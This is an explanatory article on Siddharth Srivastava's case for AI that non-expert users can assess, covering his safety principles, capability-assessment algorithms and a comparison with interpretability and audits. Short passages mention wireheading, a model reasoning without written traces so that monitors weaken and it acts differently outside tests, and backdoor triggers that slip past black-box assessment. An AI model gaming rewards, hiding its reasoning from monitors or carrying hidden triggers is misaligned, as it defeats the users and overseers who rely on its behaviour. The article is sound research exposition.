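# Siddharth Srivastava's argument for AI that ordinary users can assess and safely direct

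## Srivastava's principles for safe AI and how his position developed

Siddharth Srivastava is a computer scientist and professor at Arizona State University, where he directs the Autonomous Agents and Intelligent Robots Lab. He works on planning, the branch of AI concerned with how a machine chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal, and on robots that must plan without knowing everything about their surroundings. He is an affiliate of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Since 2021 he has argued that people who give tasks to AI systems must be able to find out what those systems can safely do. He includes users with no technical training and systems of any internal design.

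Before moving to Arizona, Srivastava earned his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, held a postdoctoral post at Berkeley and worked as a staff scientist at the United Technologies Research Center, according to Coursera's *Siddharth Srivastava, Ph.D*. Some of his early work was on planning for household robots, which have remained his standard example.

Srivastava's argument is about what he calls *taskable AI systems*, which carry out tasks that their users set and work out the many steps in between. Examples are a household robot that someone can tell to lay the table and a digital assistant that can plan a holiday. The robot's *operators* are all the people entitled to instruct it to change what it does. If a visiting grandmother may tell it to do the laundry, she is an operator, and if she has no training in AI or in the robot's design, she is also a *non-expert user*.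 The robot is a *black box* to her because she cannot see its internal workings or would not understand the code if she saw it. *Assessment* means finding out what the robot can and cannot do, under what conditions and with what effects. For example, she may need to know whether it can carry wine glasses, whether it can still do so with a dog in the kitchen, and how often it drops one.

### The first principle and its loophole

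Srivastava set out the principles in *Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI* (2021), a short paper in the "Blue Sky Ideas" format, which lets researchers propose a direction without reporting experiments. AI safety researchers try to design systems that humans can safely instruct and control, while researchers who study the future of work ask what will happen to workers who cannot do this. Srivastava treated these as parts of one question, how humans would work with AI systems, and wanted a common measure for both.

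Srivastava's principles are declarative, meaning they specify what a safe system must achieve and leave the design to its builders. For example, one team might build an assistant around a stored profile of each user, while another might treat the user's wishes as partly hidden and have the assistant calculate when it is worth learning more about them. The two assistants need different inputs and have different design parameters, so it is hard to compare their designs directly. Judging both by what they achieve makes the comparison possible, for buyers as well as researchers.

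At the bottom of the scale, Level 0, Srivastava puts systems that their builders optimise for performance alone: computing cost, appetite for training data, the quality of the resulting behaviour. Level I begins with a principle he himself calls common-sensical. P1 states that an AI system must "make it easy for its operators to use it safely". "Use" has a narrow meaning here, namely instructing the system to change its behaviour, whether by programming, speech, text or gesture. "Safely" covers everything the system does to its environment, physical or online. From the wording of P1 he draws four measures:

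- E1, how inclusive the set of operators is. A system that only people with doctoral-level knowledge of AI can operate does badly.
- E2, how easily those operators can change the system's behaviour.
- E3, the set of tasks for which they can use it.
- E4, the form of safety guarantee that comes with it. Srivastava prefers systems whose makers can state conditions under which expected risk has an upper bound.

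The measures trade off against each other. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, does very well on E1 and E2 because almost anyone can operate one without prior skill, but it does poorly on E3 because it performs one limited job. Its safety (E4) is imperfect, as it may drag on an electrical cable left on the floor, but the expected damage is small, and Srivastava thinks this is why society has broadly accepted such machines.

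An industrial robot is at the other end. Its safety depends on specialised training and a specially arranged workplace. People typically cannot enter its area while it is active, unless someone is guiding it by hand within limits on its speed and range. Only skilled engineers change what it does. The workers on shift watch it carry out predictable movements and can stop it while standing in designated safe spots. This makes E4 strong, but it means that very few people can alter the robot's behaviour (E1) and that its functions are closely controlled (E3). Srivastava observes that safety guarantees often shrink as the set of operators grows. He also cites commercial drones, whose safety depends on specially trained operators.

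In the factory example, Srivastava calls the workers on shift "day-to-day operators". But he defines an operator as someone who instructs the system to change its behaviour, and these workers do little of that beyond pressing stop. By his definition, the operators are the engineers. This matters for the half of the paper about work, because the evaluation may leave out the person standing next to the machine, whose job is most exposed to it.

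Both machines loosely comply with P1 because someone has limited either their users or their functions. That approach is harder with taskable systems. Traditional automation has a well-defined set of uses, which makes its safety easier to classify. A household robot takes on new objectives and adapts to new surroundings, so someone must also work out which instructions each group of operators may give. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car that has to decide whether to obey a child. A manufacturer could let every passenger instruct the car, or only adults who have passed an exam in assisted driving. Its choice defines the class of operators used to judge whether the car meets P1.

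Srivastava finds a loophole in P1. Training happens outside the evaluation, and none of E1 to E4 measures how much of it a person needs to count as an operator. If a dangerous product causes an accident, its maker can say that "its so-called operator was insufficiently trained" and still claim that the product satisfies P1. The maker can use this excuse for any accident, because the accident itself can be cited as proof of insufficient training. Srivastava also argues that if P1 were enough, nobody would need explainable AI, the research field that tries to make systems' decisions understandable to people, since a system can satisfy P1 and still be very hard to understand.

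### The second principle and the cost of learning

Srivastava fixes this with a small change of wording. P1 requires that operators find a system easy to use safely, while P2 requires that they can easily "learn how to use it safely". This changes who the operators are, from people already qualified to use the system to people qualified to start learning. He also adds a fifth measure, E5, which covers how easy it is to learn to use the system, what a learner must know beforehand, what the training costs, and whether it can take place on the job. Srivastava expected most AI systems then in use to do poorly on E5.

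P2 also shifts the work of training users onto the deployed system. Srivastava thought AI researchers were well placed to meet this demand, because those who build intelligent tutoring software already estimate what a learner does and doesn't know. A factory robot could combine such an estimate with explanations suited to the worker's level, introduce new functions gradually, and teach only what the worker still needs to know for the next task. It could also distinguish between operators who run fixed tasks, those who give new instructions, and those who are ready to learn how to give them.

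P2 does not entirely remove the maker's excuse, because a company could still declare that only certified engineers are qualified to begin learning. But E1 would then record a very small set of operators, and E5 a steep entry requirement, so a buyer could see the restriction before an accident. That seems a real gain, but only if someone outside the company does the scoring.

Srivastava writes that P1 alone is enough for systems that demand very little of their operators, such as the vacuum cleaner, and for non-adaptive systems that need only a small set of operators. The traditional industrial robot seems to fall into the second group. He requires P2 only for taskable systems meant to help large numbers of people who are not AI experts with a wide range of tasks. These include household robots, and robots that help workers put together complex assemblies from heavy parts, if the workers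 themselves are to give the robots new jobs.

Srivastava also argues that P2 covers AI safety as well as the future of work. Some systems can defeat their users' purposes by wireheading, or tampering with the signal that measures their success, and others infer the wrong objective from what the user told them. According to Srivastava, these systems also fail on E5, because it is hard to learn how to give them instructions specific enough to be safe. This is the least convincing step in the paper. A robot that games its instructions is certainly hard to learn to use, but the fault is in the robot, and E5 at best detects the difficulty it causes for users. An evaluator who counted hours of user training might miss the fault altogether if the robot misbehaved only rarely.

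The five measures are not yet metrics in the ordinary sense. Srivastava gives no units or thresholds for them, and no rule for weighing a gain on one against a loss on another, so they cannot be used to decide whether a very safe robot that takes a month to learn is better than a slightly riskier one that takes an hour. He acknowledges the general point, writing that making P2 measurable calls for work with the fields that study human factors.

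Srivastava's later work has followed the last part of the paper most closely. Scoring a system on E1 to E5 requires some way of examining it that works for "arbitrary internal designs". Srivastava therefore asks what minimal external interface an AI system must support so that others can evaluate it independently. He notes that the need is greater for systems that learn or receive updates after deployment. He also expects the difficulty of the examination to depend on which questions a system can answer. For example, asking a manufacturing robot in which situations it could build a given assembly would be much quicker than testing its response to every possible situation, if the robot could answer.

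He proposes two modest requirements. The system must accept high-level instructions, as any taskable system does, and it must connect to a simulator, software that stands in for the real environment and lets an evaluator watch what the instructions lead to. He regards both requirements as natural because developers already test their systems in simulators. Work with his students Pulkit Verma and Shashank Marpally had suggested that a program could choose the test instructions itself and use the responses to build a readable account of what a black-box system can do. Developers could still design the system's internals however they liked.

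Srivastava predicts that companies would have a market incentive to cooperate, because the public would favour products with interfaces that allow more efficient and accurate independent assessment. He offers no evidence for this, and his own example is mild evidence against it. By his account, people accepted robot vacuum cleaners because the expected damage was low, and independent assessment played no part. Buyers may care more about assessment when a machine can handle medicines or make payments. The paper leaves that open, and does not mention any legal requirement that might make companies provide such interfaces if buyers did not demand them.

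### From principles to continual assessment

The concern with users was fairly new in Srivastava's public statements. In August 2020, just after winning a career award from the US National Science Foundation, he was talking mainly about the competence of robots. He asked in Arizona State University's *AI and the science of abstraction* what a household robot should do if it finds a cat asleep in the dirty laundry. "Constantly asking humans for help is counterproductive," he said, and robots should fall back on people only when necessary. The 2021 paper added the perspective of the person who has to decide how far to trust the robot.

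Over the next two years his group turned from the principles to the interface. In a paper that CHAI's *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2022) summarises, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava gave a further reason for automating the questions: users may not know which ones to ask to understand a system's limits. In 2023 Verma opened *User Driven Assessment of Adaptive Taskable AI Systems*, a poster on his doctoral work with Srivastava, by asking how a non-expert would assess what an AI system can do. The title reflects the whole programme's move towards adaptive systems.

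Srivastava organised a symposium on this theme, "User-Aligned Assessment of Adaptive AI Systems", with Verma, Rohan Chitnis, Georgios Fainekos and Hazem Torfah. It was held at Stanford University on 25–27 March 2024 as one of eight spring symposia of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). "User-aligned" means fitted to the aims, preferences and vocabulary of the particular user. Before the meeting, in the Arizona State University article *Siddharth Srivastava plans new AI symposium*, he called for research on "third-party and user-driven assessment" of systems that can learn and plan. The article illustrates the difficulty with a household robot, whose engineers cannot see each home it will work in or know what the people there will do.

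The joint call for the symposium, which the AAIR Lab hosts on its site, describes the research problem as one of change after deployment. Requirements, users' objectives and the environment all change, and the system may change too. Designers normally use verification and validation to check that a product meets its specification and serves its purpose. The organisers contrast their problem with these checks because the checks presuppose that the specification is available in advance. Srivastava and Fainekos argued in a 2024 paper, *Safety Beyond Verification*, that assessment has to be continual and start from the user's question.

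The call also mentioned regulators, whom the 2021 paper does not discuss. The organisers wanted AI systems that are efficient at their tasks, safe for diverse groups of users, and compliant with the relevant regulatory frameworks. The first two requirements are recognisably Level 0 and P1. The third suggests a different reason for companies to cooperate, though the organisers presented the form of such regulation as an open problem and endorsed no particular rule.

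Verma and Srivastava recorded the participants' response in a section they wrote for the report by Coates, Goswami and colleagues on the whole series. They saw a common theme in the talks: the gap between the objectives developers set at the start and those end users really have, which may change over time. Most of the examples came from transport and medicine. The participants also debated whether large language models should explain other systems built on large language models. Some feared that the explanations would be degenerate or uninformative, and the consensus was to be cautious about trusting the models' output. This concern applies directly to Srivastava's proposal, since an independent assessment is of little use to a non-expert if the assessor is itself a black box that nobody has assessed.

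In February 2025 he and Verma taught a tutorial, *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, at AAAI's annual conference. On the slides, they reduced the problem to one question: how would a user know what their current AI system can do safely? They wrote that the designer "is out of the loop", because the system's code adapts in ways unknown to the designer and the user faces constraints in the system that nobody has told them about. They defined user-driven assessment as an end-to-end check of a system's capabilities from the user's perspective, and added that it must be continual and specific to both the deployment and the user.

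The tutorial also handled the classic safety problems differently from the 2021 paper. In that paper, Srivastava counted wireheading as a failure on E5, which concerns what an operator can learn. In the tutorial, Srivastava and Verma placed wireheading, reward misspecification and harmful side effects along the path from what the user intends, to what the user specifies, to what the system computes, to what happens in the world. This placement is better because it allows for faults at any point on the path, including points where no amount of user training would help.

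The next meeting was a workshop at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Montreal in August 2025. Its call, *User-Aligned Assessment of Adaptive AI Systems*, repeats most of the 2024 text word for word. YooJung Choi, a colleague of Srivastava's at Arizona State, had replaced Chitnis among the organisers. The call adds little evidence about Srivastava's views, except that the group saw no reason to restate the problem over those seventeen months.

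Choi, Fainekos, Srivastava and Torfah then organised a seminar on 25–30 January 2026 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science that hosts small research meetings. The 34 participants came mostly from universities, with a few from companies such as Lockheed Martin and Nissan. The organisers' statement of purpose, in Schloss Dagstuhl's *User-Aligned Assessment of AI Systems*, consists largely of questions, some of them surprisingly basic for a programme five years old. For instance, the organisers asked when a non-expert user needs to assess an AI system at all, and whether assessment should differ between robots and purely computational agents. They also asked what protocols and interfaces new AI systems should provide to support assessment after deployment. This returned to the 2021 question about the minimal interface, with a group that now included specialists in formal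 methods, the mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its specification. The organisers also wrote that the assessment of adaptive systems had received relatively little research attention.

The labels P1 and P2 and the measures E1 to E5 appear neither in the calls for these meetings nor in the 2024 paper with Fainekos. Teaching operators, the purpose of E5, is also less prominent in these texts, though Srivastava continued to work on it. The US Office of Naval Research funded his project "Adaptive Training and Education for Adaptive AI Systems" from May 2023 to April 2026, according to Arizona State University's *Siddharth Srivastava*, and an earlier one on shipboard assistants for troubleshooting AI systems. The joint texts, however, deal mostly with how a person finds out what a system can do now, rather than how a person learns to use it. A software update can make such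 an assessment out of date, so someone has to repeat it. Srivastava mentioned updates in one sentence of the 2021 paper, but by 2024 they were a main reason for the research.

In February 2026 he told Arizona State's student newspaper, The State Press (*ASU's AAIR Lab increases autonomous robot reasoning*), that people will use AI more productively once "users can identify what their AI systems can safely do" and then let the systems do it autonomously. He said researchers must make such assessment efficient "even while the systems are changing". As in 2020, he wanted robots that do not keep asking for help, but now he also wanted users to know beforehand which jobs they could safely leave to the robots. His doctoral student Daniel Bramblett told the newspaper that the lab was also studying how confident a user needs to be before assigning a task.

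## How a system's abilities can be learned by questioning it

Srivastava's group has built assessment programs that design their own tests, so the user does not have to. Such a program starts from a concept vocabulary, a list of true-or-false statements that the user understands, such as "the robot is holding the cup". Each statement comes with code that checks whether it is true at a given moment. The program gives the robot instructions, usually in a simulator, records what happens and returns a capability model. For each thing the robot can do on instruction, the model lists the conditions required, the possible results and the probability of each result.

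The system needs only a simple query-response interface. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) requires the system to name its capabilities and carry out sequences of them, which is close to the minimal interface Srivastava called for in 2021. The paper's algorithm, Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation (QACE), works entirely from the system's behaviour, so the system does not need a description of its own abilities.

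### How QACE chooses its tests

The paper's running example is a café robot that moves plates and cans between tables, the counter and a dishwasher. The simulator tracks the position and angle of every object as continuous numbers, which would mean little to a waiter. The vocabulary reduces these numbers to five kinds of statement: the robot is at a certain place, its arm is empty, it has charge, an item is at a certain place, and the robot is holding an item. One of the robot's capabilities is called "pick-item", but a user can't tell from the name when the instruction will work or what else it might do.

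For every capability, QACE considers each statement both as a condition and as an effect. There are three hypotheses about a condition: the statement must be true, must be false, or is irrelevant. Likewise, the capability may make a statement true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. With five statements, there are 243 (3⁵) possible sets of conditions for picking up an item. QACE avoids testing every combination by settling one statement at a time, so the number of tests grows only linearly with the number of statements and capabilities.

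The extended version of the paper works through an example in which QACE must find out whether a robot needs charge to move. QACE begins with two of the hypotheses, "must be charged" and "must not be charged", and uses planning software to find a test that would turn out differently under each. The planner keeps two imaginary copies of the world, one for each hypothesis, and searches for instructions that lead to different results in the two copies. Here the test is to tell a charged robot to move. The robot moves, so QACE discards "must not be charged". It then compares "must be charged" with "irrelevant" by giving the same instruction when the battery is flat. The robot doesn't move, so QACE discards "irrelevant" and records charge as a condition.

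The failure was informative because the program had started from a situation in which the robot could move and had changed only the charge. Early in an assessment, the program may not have found such a situation. If the robot then fails partway through a test, the cause could be the statement under study or some other, undiscovered condition. Verma and colleagues therefore designed QACE to keep both hypotheses, choose a new starting situation and plan another test. QACE also builds a pool of situations in which the robot's capabilities work, and uses what it has learned to reach more of them. If that fails, it searches at random, which in the worst case takes exponentially long. Verma and colleagues report that in practice the pool always contained at least one workable situation.

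Because the same instruction can have different results, QACE runs each test several times (five in the paper's experiments). If a statement changes in any run, QACE records the change as a possible effect. Finally, it estimates the probability of each result by dividing the number of times that result occurred by the number of times the robot used the capability.

### What a user can learn about the café robot

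In the paper's example, the robot can pick up an item only if its arm is empty, it has charge, and it is in the same place as the item. The attempt then has three possible results:

- With probability 0.7, the robot ends up holding the item.
- With probability 0.2, the battery loses its charge and the item stays where it was.
- With probability 0.1, nothing changes.

Suppose a waiter lets the robot try once more after a failure. The robot cannot try again with a flat battery, so a second attempt is possible only if the first changed nothing. The retry therefore raises the chance of success from 0.7 to only 0.77 (0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7), while a waiter who thought the robot could always try again would expect 0.91. Even unlimited retries would raise it only to about 0.78. These figures follow from the paper's probabilities but do not appear in the paper. Recharging the robot between attempts would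 raise the chance to 0.91, so the waiter should keep a charger nearby. The waiter could not have learned this from the 70% success rate alone.

"Nothing changes" means only that none of the five kinds of statement changed. If the arm knocks a sugar bowl onto the floor while failing to grip a can, the result may still count as "no change" unless the bowl is one of the items the program tracks. If the robot cracks a glass while lifting it, the model records a success, because the vocabulary has no statement for breakage. More testing would not help, because someone has to think of the hazard beforehand and write a statement for it, and a non-expert user may find it hard to notice that one is missing.

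### How far the guarantees and experiments go

Verma and colleagues prove two theorems about QACE. The first concerns the model before QACE adds probabilities. If the vocabulary can express the system's true behaviour and QACE uses the whole vocabulary, the model contains every possible change and no impossible ones. If QACE uses only part of the vocabulary, the model still contains no impossible changes but may miss some possible ones. The second theorem is that the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of repetitions per test goes to infinity, provided the effects are identifiable. Effects are identifiable if, in at least one situation, an observer could tell from the outcome which effect had occurred. The café robot meets this requirement because a full hand, a flat battery and no change are easy to tell apart.

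Rare events are the method's weak point for safety. The proof of completeness appears to assume that every possible effect will occur during the repeated runs, but the default five repetitions may not be enough. By the authors' formula, the café robot would attempt to pick up an item at least 50 times during an assessment. An accident with a probability of one in a hundred would have about a 60% chance of never occurring in 50 attempts. Bringing that chance below 5% would take roughly 300 attempts. QACE can run more repetitions, but the user would need to know that the default number could easily miss such an accident.

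The experiments covered five simulated agents: the café robot, a warehouse robot, a driving agent, a first-responder robot and an elevator controller. The authors compared QACE with GLIB, an earlier method that learns by setting an agent distant goals, in the four settings where GLIB could run. They ran each method 30 times per setting, training on problems with at most seven objects and testing on larger ones. They scored each model by its variational distance, which is roughly the average gap between its predictions and the agent's true behaviour.

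In every comparison, QACE needed at most 4% of the samples that one version of GLIB needed to reach its own best accuracy. It also learned faster in three of the four settings. GLIB did slightly better with the warehouse robot. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the robot having only two capabilities, but their appendix lists four for it and two for the driving agent, so the explanation is doubtful.

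The efficiency gain is large, but the comparison somewhat favoured QACE. GLIB was not designed for assessment, and the authors adapted it because they knew of no other method that composed questions for such systems. The four agents used in the comparison also came from standard planning problems, whose rules fit the kind of description QACE produces. The café robot was a harder case because its simulator used continuous positions and its planner worked out detailed arm movements. QACE learned an accurate model there too, but it was not compared with another method.

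### Capabilities that nobody listed

QACE must start with a list of capability names. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2022), by Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, had already removed that requirement for a simpler class of systems. Its example is a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the hero must defeat a monster, take a key and leave through a door. The system playing the game receives pixels and acts through five keystrokes. A list of those keystrokes would not show whether the system can defeat the monster, because that depends on how well it plans.

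The assessment program gives the system random tasks, records what it does and translates the recording into the user's vocabulary. The program ignores the many small movements that change nothing in that vocabulary. When a statement in the translation does change, for example when the monster Ganon in the Zelda game is no longer alive, the program notes a candidate capability. It then completes its description of the capabilities by asking whether the system can get from one specified situation to another. In the Zelda game it found six capabilities, including "defeat Ganon" and "open door". The method also worked on three other games, but it assumed that the same action always has the same result.

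The vocabulary for these games also had no statement for which way the player was facing, although some keystrokes work only in certain directions. This did little harm because the system could turn around by itself. The method assumes that a system can always move between situations that look identical in the user's vocabulary. That assumption is reasonable for the direction a player faces, but it would fail if the missing detail were something the system couldn't undo, such as a crack in a glass.

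Verma, Marpally and Srivastava also tested whether people understood the descriptions. They recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the answers of 84 after screening. Of these, 41 had read descriptions of the keystrokes and 43 had read plain-English descriptions of the six capabilities. Both groups answered five multiple-choice questions about how Link could get from one pictured situation to another. The capability group was significantly faster on all five questions and gave more correct answers.

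The same 43 people also matched each capability to one of eight short summaries. All of them chose correctly for four of the six capabilities, 91% for "go next to door", and 84% for "pick key".

These results are encouraging, but the task was easy. Participants had already read the rules of the game, and the keystroke group had to compare long strings of key presses, which would slow anyone down. The descriptions contained no probabilities, so the study does not show whether a café worker would see why a retry adds so little. Nor does it show whether a capability model would lead anyone to use a robot more safely. The papers on QACE and the later methods report no studies with human participants.

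### Reassessment after an update

A capability model can become wrong when a system learns, breaks or receives new software. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, give the example of a planetary rover that needs a half-charged battery to collect a rock sample. After an update it needs a full battery, but the mission planners do not know this. Testing the rover from scratch would reveal the change, but it would require many questions about abilities that had not changed.

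Their method starts with the old model and a short recording of the updated system. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the old model, marks the affected entries as unknown and tests only those. New abilities are fairly easy to find this way because the system may use them. Lost abilities are harder to find, since a rover that can no longer take a sample on half a battery does something else. The authors therefore have the system plan the shortest possible route to its goal. If the old model predicts a shorter route than the one the system takes, the system has probably lost an ability.

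The authors tried the method on six standard planning problems. When half the entries in the model had changed, it needed an average of 61 queries for the rover problem, against 316 for an earlier method that questioned the system about everything. In the smallest problem, the averages were 6.5 and 15. These are the counts at equal accuracy, but the earlier method would eventually learn a perfect model and the newer one often would not. With more than half the entries changed, the newer method was at least 70% accurate in five of the six problems.

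The remaining errors are dangerous. If the recording shows no sign of a change, the old entry stays in the model and the user continues to rely on it. Nayyar and colleagues give no rule for deciding when a system has changed so much that a full reassessment would be better. The method also assumes predictable actions, and a household robot may have no setting that makes it plan the shortest route. The method would work best as a frequent check between full assessments.

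### Agents built on language models

The methods above learned about planners and simple game players. In *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to agents built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots. Their method, Probabilistic Capability Model Learning (PCML), discovers an agent's capabilities and learns a probabilistic model of them. It also allows for alternative conditions, such as that a vacuuming robot must either have charge or be at its charger.

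PCML keeps two models of the system. The pessimistic model covers only situations PCML has already seen, while the optimistic one extends each observed pattern to any situation the evidence has not ruled out. PCML searches for instructions on which the two models make very different predictions, runs them 25 times and updates both models. It returns the pessimistic model when time runs out or 20 tests in a row add nothing new.

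The authors tested several kinds of system:

- an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini that moved through a small grid with locked doors and lava
- a simulated robot arm, based on an earlier system called SayCan, which used a small Llama model to choose its actions
- a vision-language model that moved blocks by looking at pictures of them
- an agent trained by trial and error to cook in the game *Overcooked*
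- a conventional planner

Compared with a program that used the same learning method but chose its instructions at random, PCML had about 60% less error for the grid agent and the cooking agent, and about 20% less for the robot arm. The smaller gain for the arm is understandable, as its behaviour was so erratic that even a well-chosen test revealed little. Each result comes from only five runs.

The learned models exposed odd failures. The grid agent reached the north-west quarter in only 10% of attempts, and it would pick up a key and open a door that it did not need. It fetched the blue key 80% of the time when it started in the north-west, but failed when it started near the key. The robot arm put a green block on a yellow one in about 6% of attempts, and in 40% it picked up the whole tower. All the language models here were small and are far behind the best of late 2026, so the success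 rates are weak evidence of what such agents can now do. The program found these failures without access to the systems' internals, which is what matters for Srivastava's argument.

QACE learns general rules, such as how the café robot picks up any item from any table. Bramblett and colleagues also tried to learn general rules for their agents, but the predictions were poor. The grid agent, for example, could fetch a key from some quarters but not from others with the same connections. PCML therefore describes particular objects and places, and a user who moved the furniture might need a new assessment. Its pessimistic model may also be hard to read, because each condition is built from complete descriptions of observed situations. The 2022 study tested much shorter descriptions.

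The accuracy scores also exclude rules under which the agent never achieved its aim. The authors removed these rules before scoring to focus on what the agent could do. A user concerned with safety would also want to know how accurately the model predicts what happens when the agent fails.

### What the simulator leaves out

In the reported experiments, all these methods rely on a simulator, which Verma and colleagues acknowledge users may not have. QACE can also question a real robot where mistakes are harmless, but its authors leave determining when this is safe to future work. PCML also needs the simulator to be able to return to any earlier situation. That is easy in a grid game but much harder for a digital assistant that books flights, since someone would have to build a resettable copy of the booking sites. The results hold for the user's home only if the simulator resembles it and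 the system behaves the same way in both.

QACE also assumes that the world is fully observable, so the program can always check whether each statement in the vocabulary is true. A simulator can provide this, but a robot in a real kitchen may not know what is behind a cupboard door. The formal definition of QACE's task also requires a static environment, in which nothing changes unless the robot changes it. A kitchen with a dog in it does not meet that condition. If the dog runs under the wheels of a robot carrying wine glasses, a model learned in an empty simulated kitchen gives the user no probability for what happens next.

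## How the position differs from interpretability and expert audits

A capability model misses whatever its vocabulary and simulator leave out, so a user may wonder whether another kind of examination would suit her better. Suppose she wants a digital assistant to reorganise ten years of files, including family photographs, tax records and documents she shares with colleagues. Her main worry is that it will destroy something she can't replace. The table compares four ways to address that worry.

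| Approach | Who asks | What they examine | What they produce | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Researchers, often at the company that built the model | The model's internal activity as it handles the files | An account of what drove its choices | Specialists |
| Explanation of a single decision | The user | One thing the assistant did, such as moving a folder | A reason for that action | The user, if she knows what to ask |
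| Expert audit | Outside auditors | The assistant's outputs and, with more access, its internals and training records | A report on risks to many users | Regulators, buyers and the developer |
| User-driven assessment | The user, through an assessment program | What the assistant does with test instructions | A capability model in her vocabulary | The user |

Suppose the assistant sometimes overwrites a file when it merges two folders that hold different files with the same name. An interpretability researcher could examine the model's internal activity during the merge and might find that it had treated the two files as duplicates. An explanation tool could give the user the same reason, but only after the loss, and only if she noticed it and asked. An auditor could run thousands of merges on sample folders and perhaps trace the fault to the training data. The finding would protect many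 people at once, though the sample folders might look nothing like hers.

An assessment program of Srivastava's kind would try merges on a copy of a user's folders. It might report that every file survives with probability 0.95 and that one of two files with the same name disappears with probability 0.05 (both figures are invented). The user could read this beforehand and rename the files. She would not learn why the fault occurs, and the program would catch it only if the vocabulary could express whether each file still exists. This example extrapolates from the group's experiments with language models, which used small grids and simulated blocks.

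### Explanation as an aid

Srivastava worked on explanation before he proposed his principles. He wrote a 2018 paper with Sreedharan and Kambhampati on fitting explanations to a user's level of expertise, and the three joined David Smith in 2019 to study how a planner can explain that a problem has no solution. In the 2021 paper, Srivastava gives explainable AI "a key role" in E5, the measure of how easily people learn to use a system. For example, a user who asks why an AI assistant archived her tax records may learn that it sorts files by when she last opened them, and she can then tell it to leave those records alone next time.

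Srivastava also expects more transparent systems to be easier to evaluate, but he does not test this. If he is right, assessors will work faster when a maker reveals more than the minimal interface requires.

Explanation tools answer users' questions, but non-experts often don't know what to ask, a problem that Verma, Marpally and Srivastava raised. The owner of the files would have to ask about duplicate names without knowing that the assistant merges folders. For an assessment program, the vocabulary needs only the statement "this file exists", and she can think of that much more easily than the sequence of events that might make it false.

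### Interpretability in late 2026

For years, the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic mainly aimed to understand everything inside a model, which would seem to be the most thorough check. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) described a substantial shift towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text have worked better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a year before Anthropic's update.

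Some researchers are more hopeful about the original aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the startup Goodfire, argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He thinks the field misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He calls this a working hypothesis.

Even if he is right, the owner of the files would need someone to explain what facts about neurons mean for her photographs. The model is also only one part of the assistant. If a file disappears because the synchronisation software mishandles a renamed folder, inspecting the model may not reveal the fault, but a trial on a copy could, provided the copy included that software. Tools that produce text are closer to what she needs, since a monitor could warn her during the job that the assistant was treating two different files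 as duplicates. But such a monitor needs access to the model's internals, so she would depend on the developer to run it or let someone else run it.

One of Lindsey's reasons for the shift is that monitors that read a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Srivastava's methods are less affected by this change because they measure the effects of an assistant's actions, such as a missing file, which can be detected even if the assistant doesn't write down its reasons. The methods could still fail if the unwritten reasons lead the assistant to act differently outside the test.

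### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-developed case against relying on behaviour alone. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only give a system inputs and observe its outputs. *White-box* access lets the auditor inspect the system's internals, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and train the model further. *Outside-the-box* access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

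Their first reason is that auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to judge which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. An extreme case is a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger planted in a model. The file assistant might handle every folder correctly except those containing a certain phrase. White-box access lets an auditor calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards failure, which makes the search far more efficient. The advantage is clearest for images, because text is harder to adjust in tiny steps. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that people writing prompts still produce some of the most effective attacks on language models.

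Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying a system's parts separately. If the assistant refuses to delete a folder, an auditor can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the command. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

Casper and colleagues also want evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is a chatbot that might pander to its user's politics. Black-box testers can only collect conversations and look for pandering. An auditor with access to the model's internals could check whether its activity differs between users who call themselves conservative and those who call themselves liberal. If no classifier can use that activity to distinguish the two groups, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way. Further training can reveal other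 problems, because a small number of new examples sometimes restores a harmful ability the developer had tried to remove.

Casper and colleagues were writing about external audits for AI governance, so applying their objections to Srivastava's proposal is an inference. The objection that matters most for his proposal is that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions. QACE's guarantees rest on such assumptions, notably that the vocabulary can express the system's true behaviour. A backdoor breaks that assumption. If the file assistant deletes any folder containing a certain phrase, and the vocabulary has no statement about the phrase, the capability model will probably show nothing wrong. This objection is serious for assistants built on models trained on vast amounts of internet text, but much weaker for a café robot whose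 planner follows known rules.

A partial reply is that the auditor is looking for the worst the assistant could do to anyone, while the user wants to know what it will probably do to her folders. An auditor with access to all the model's weights still doesn't know how she names her files, and the audit may predate the latest update. Casper and colleagues also say that being able to query a system, as in black-box testing, is useful, and they recommend deeper access when people want more scrutiny. On this view, the user needs experts to search for backdoors and her own assessment to cover the merge. She would also have to trust the experts, whether they worked for a regulator or someone else.

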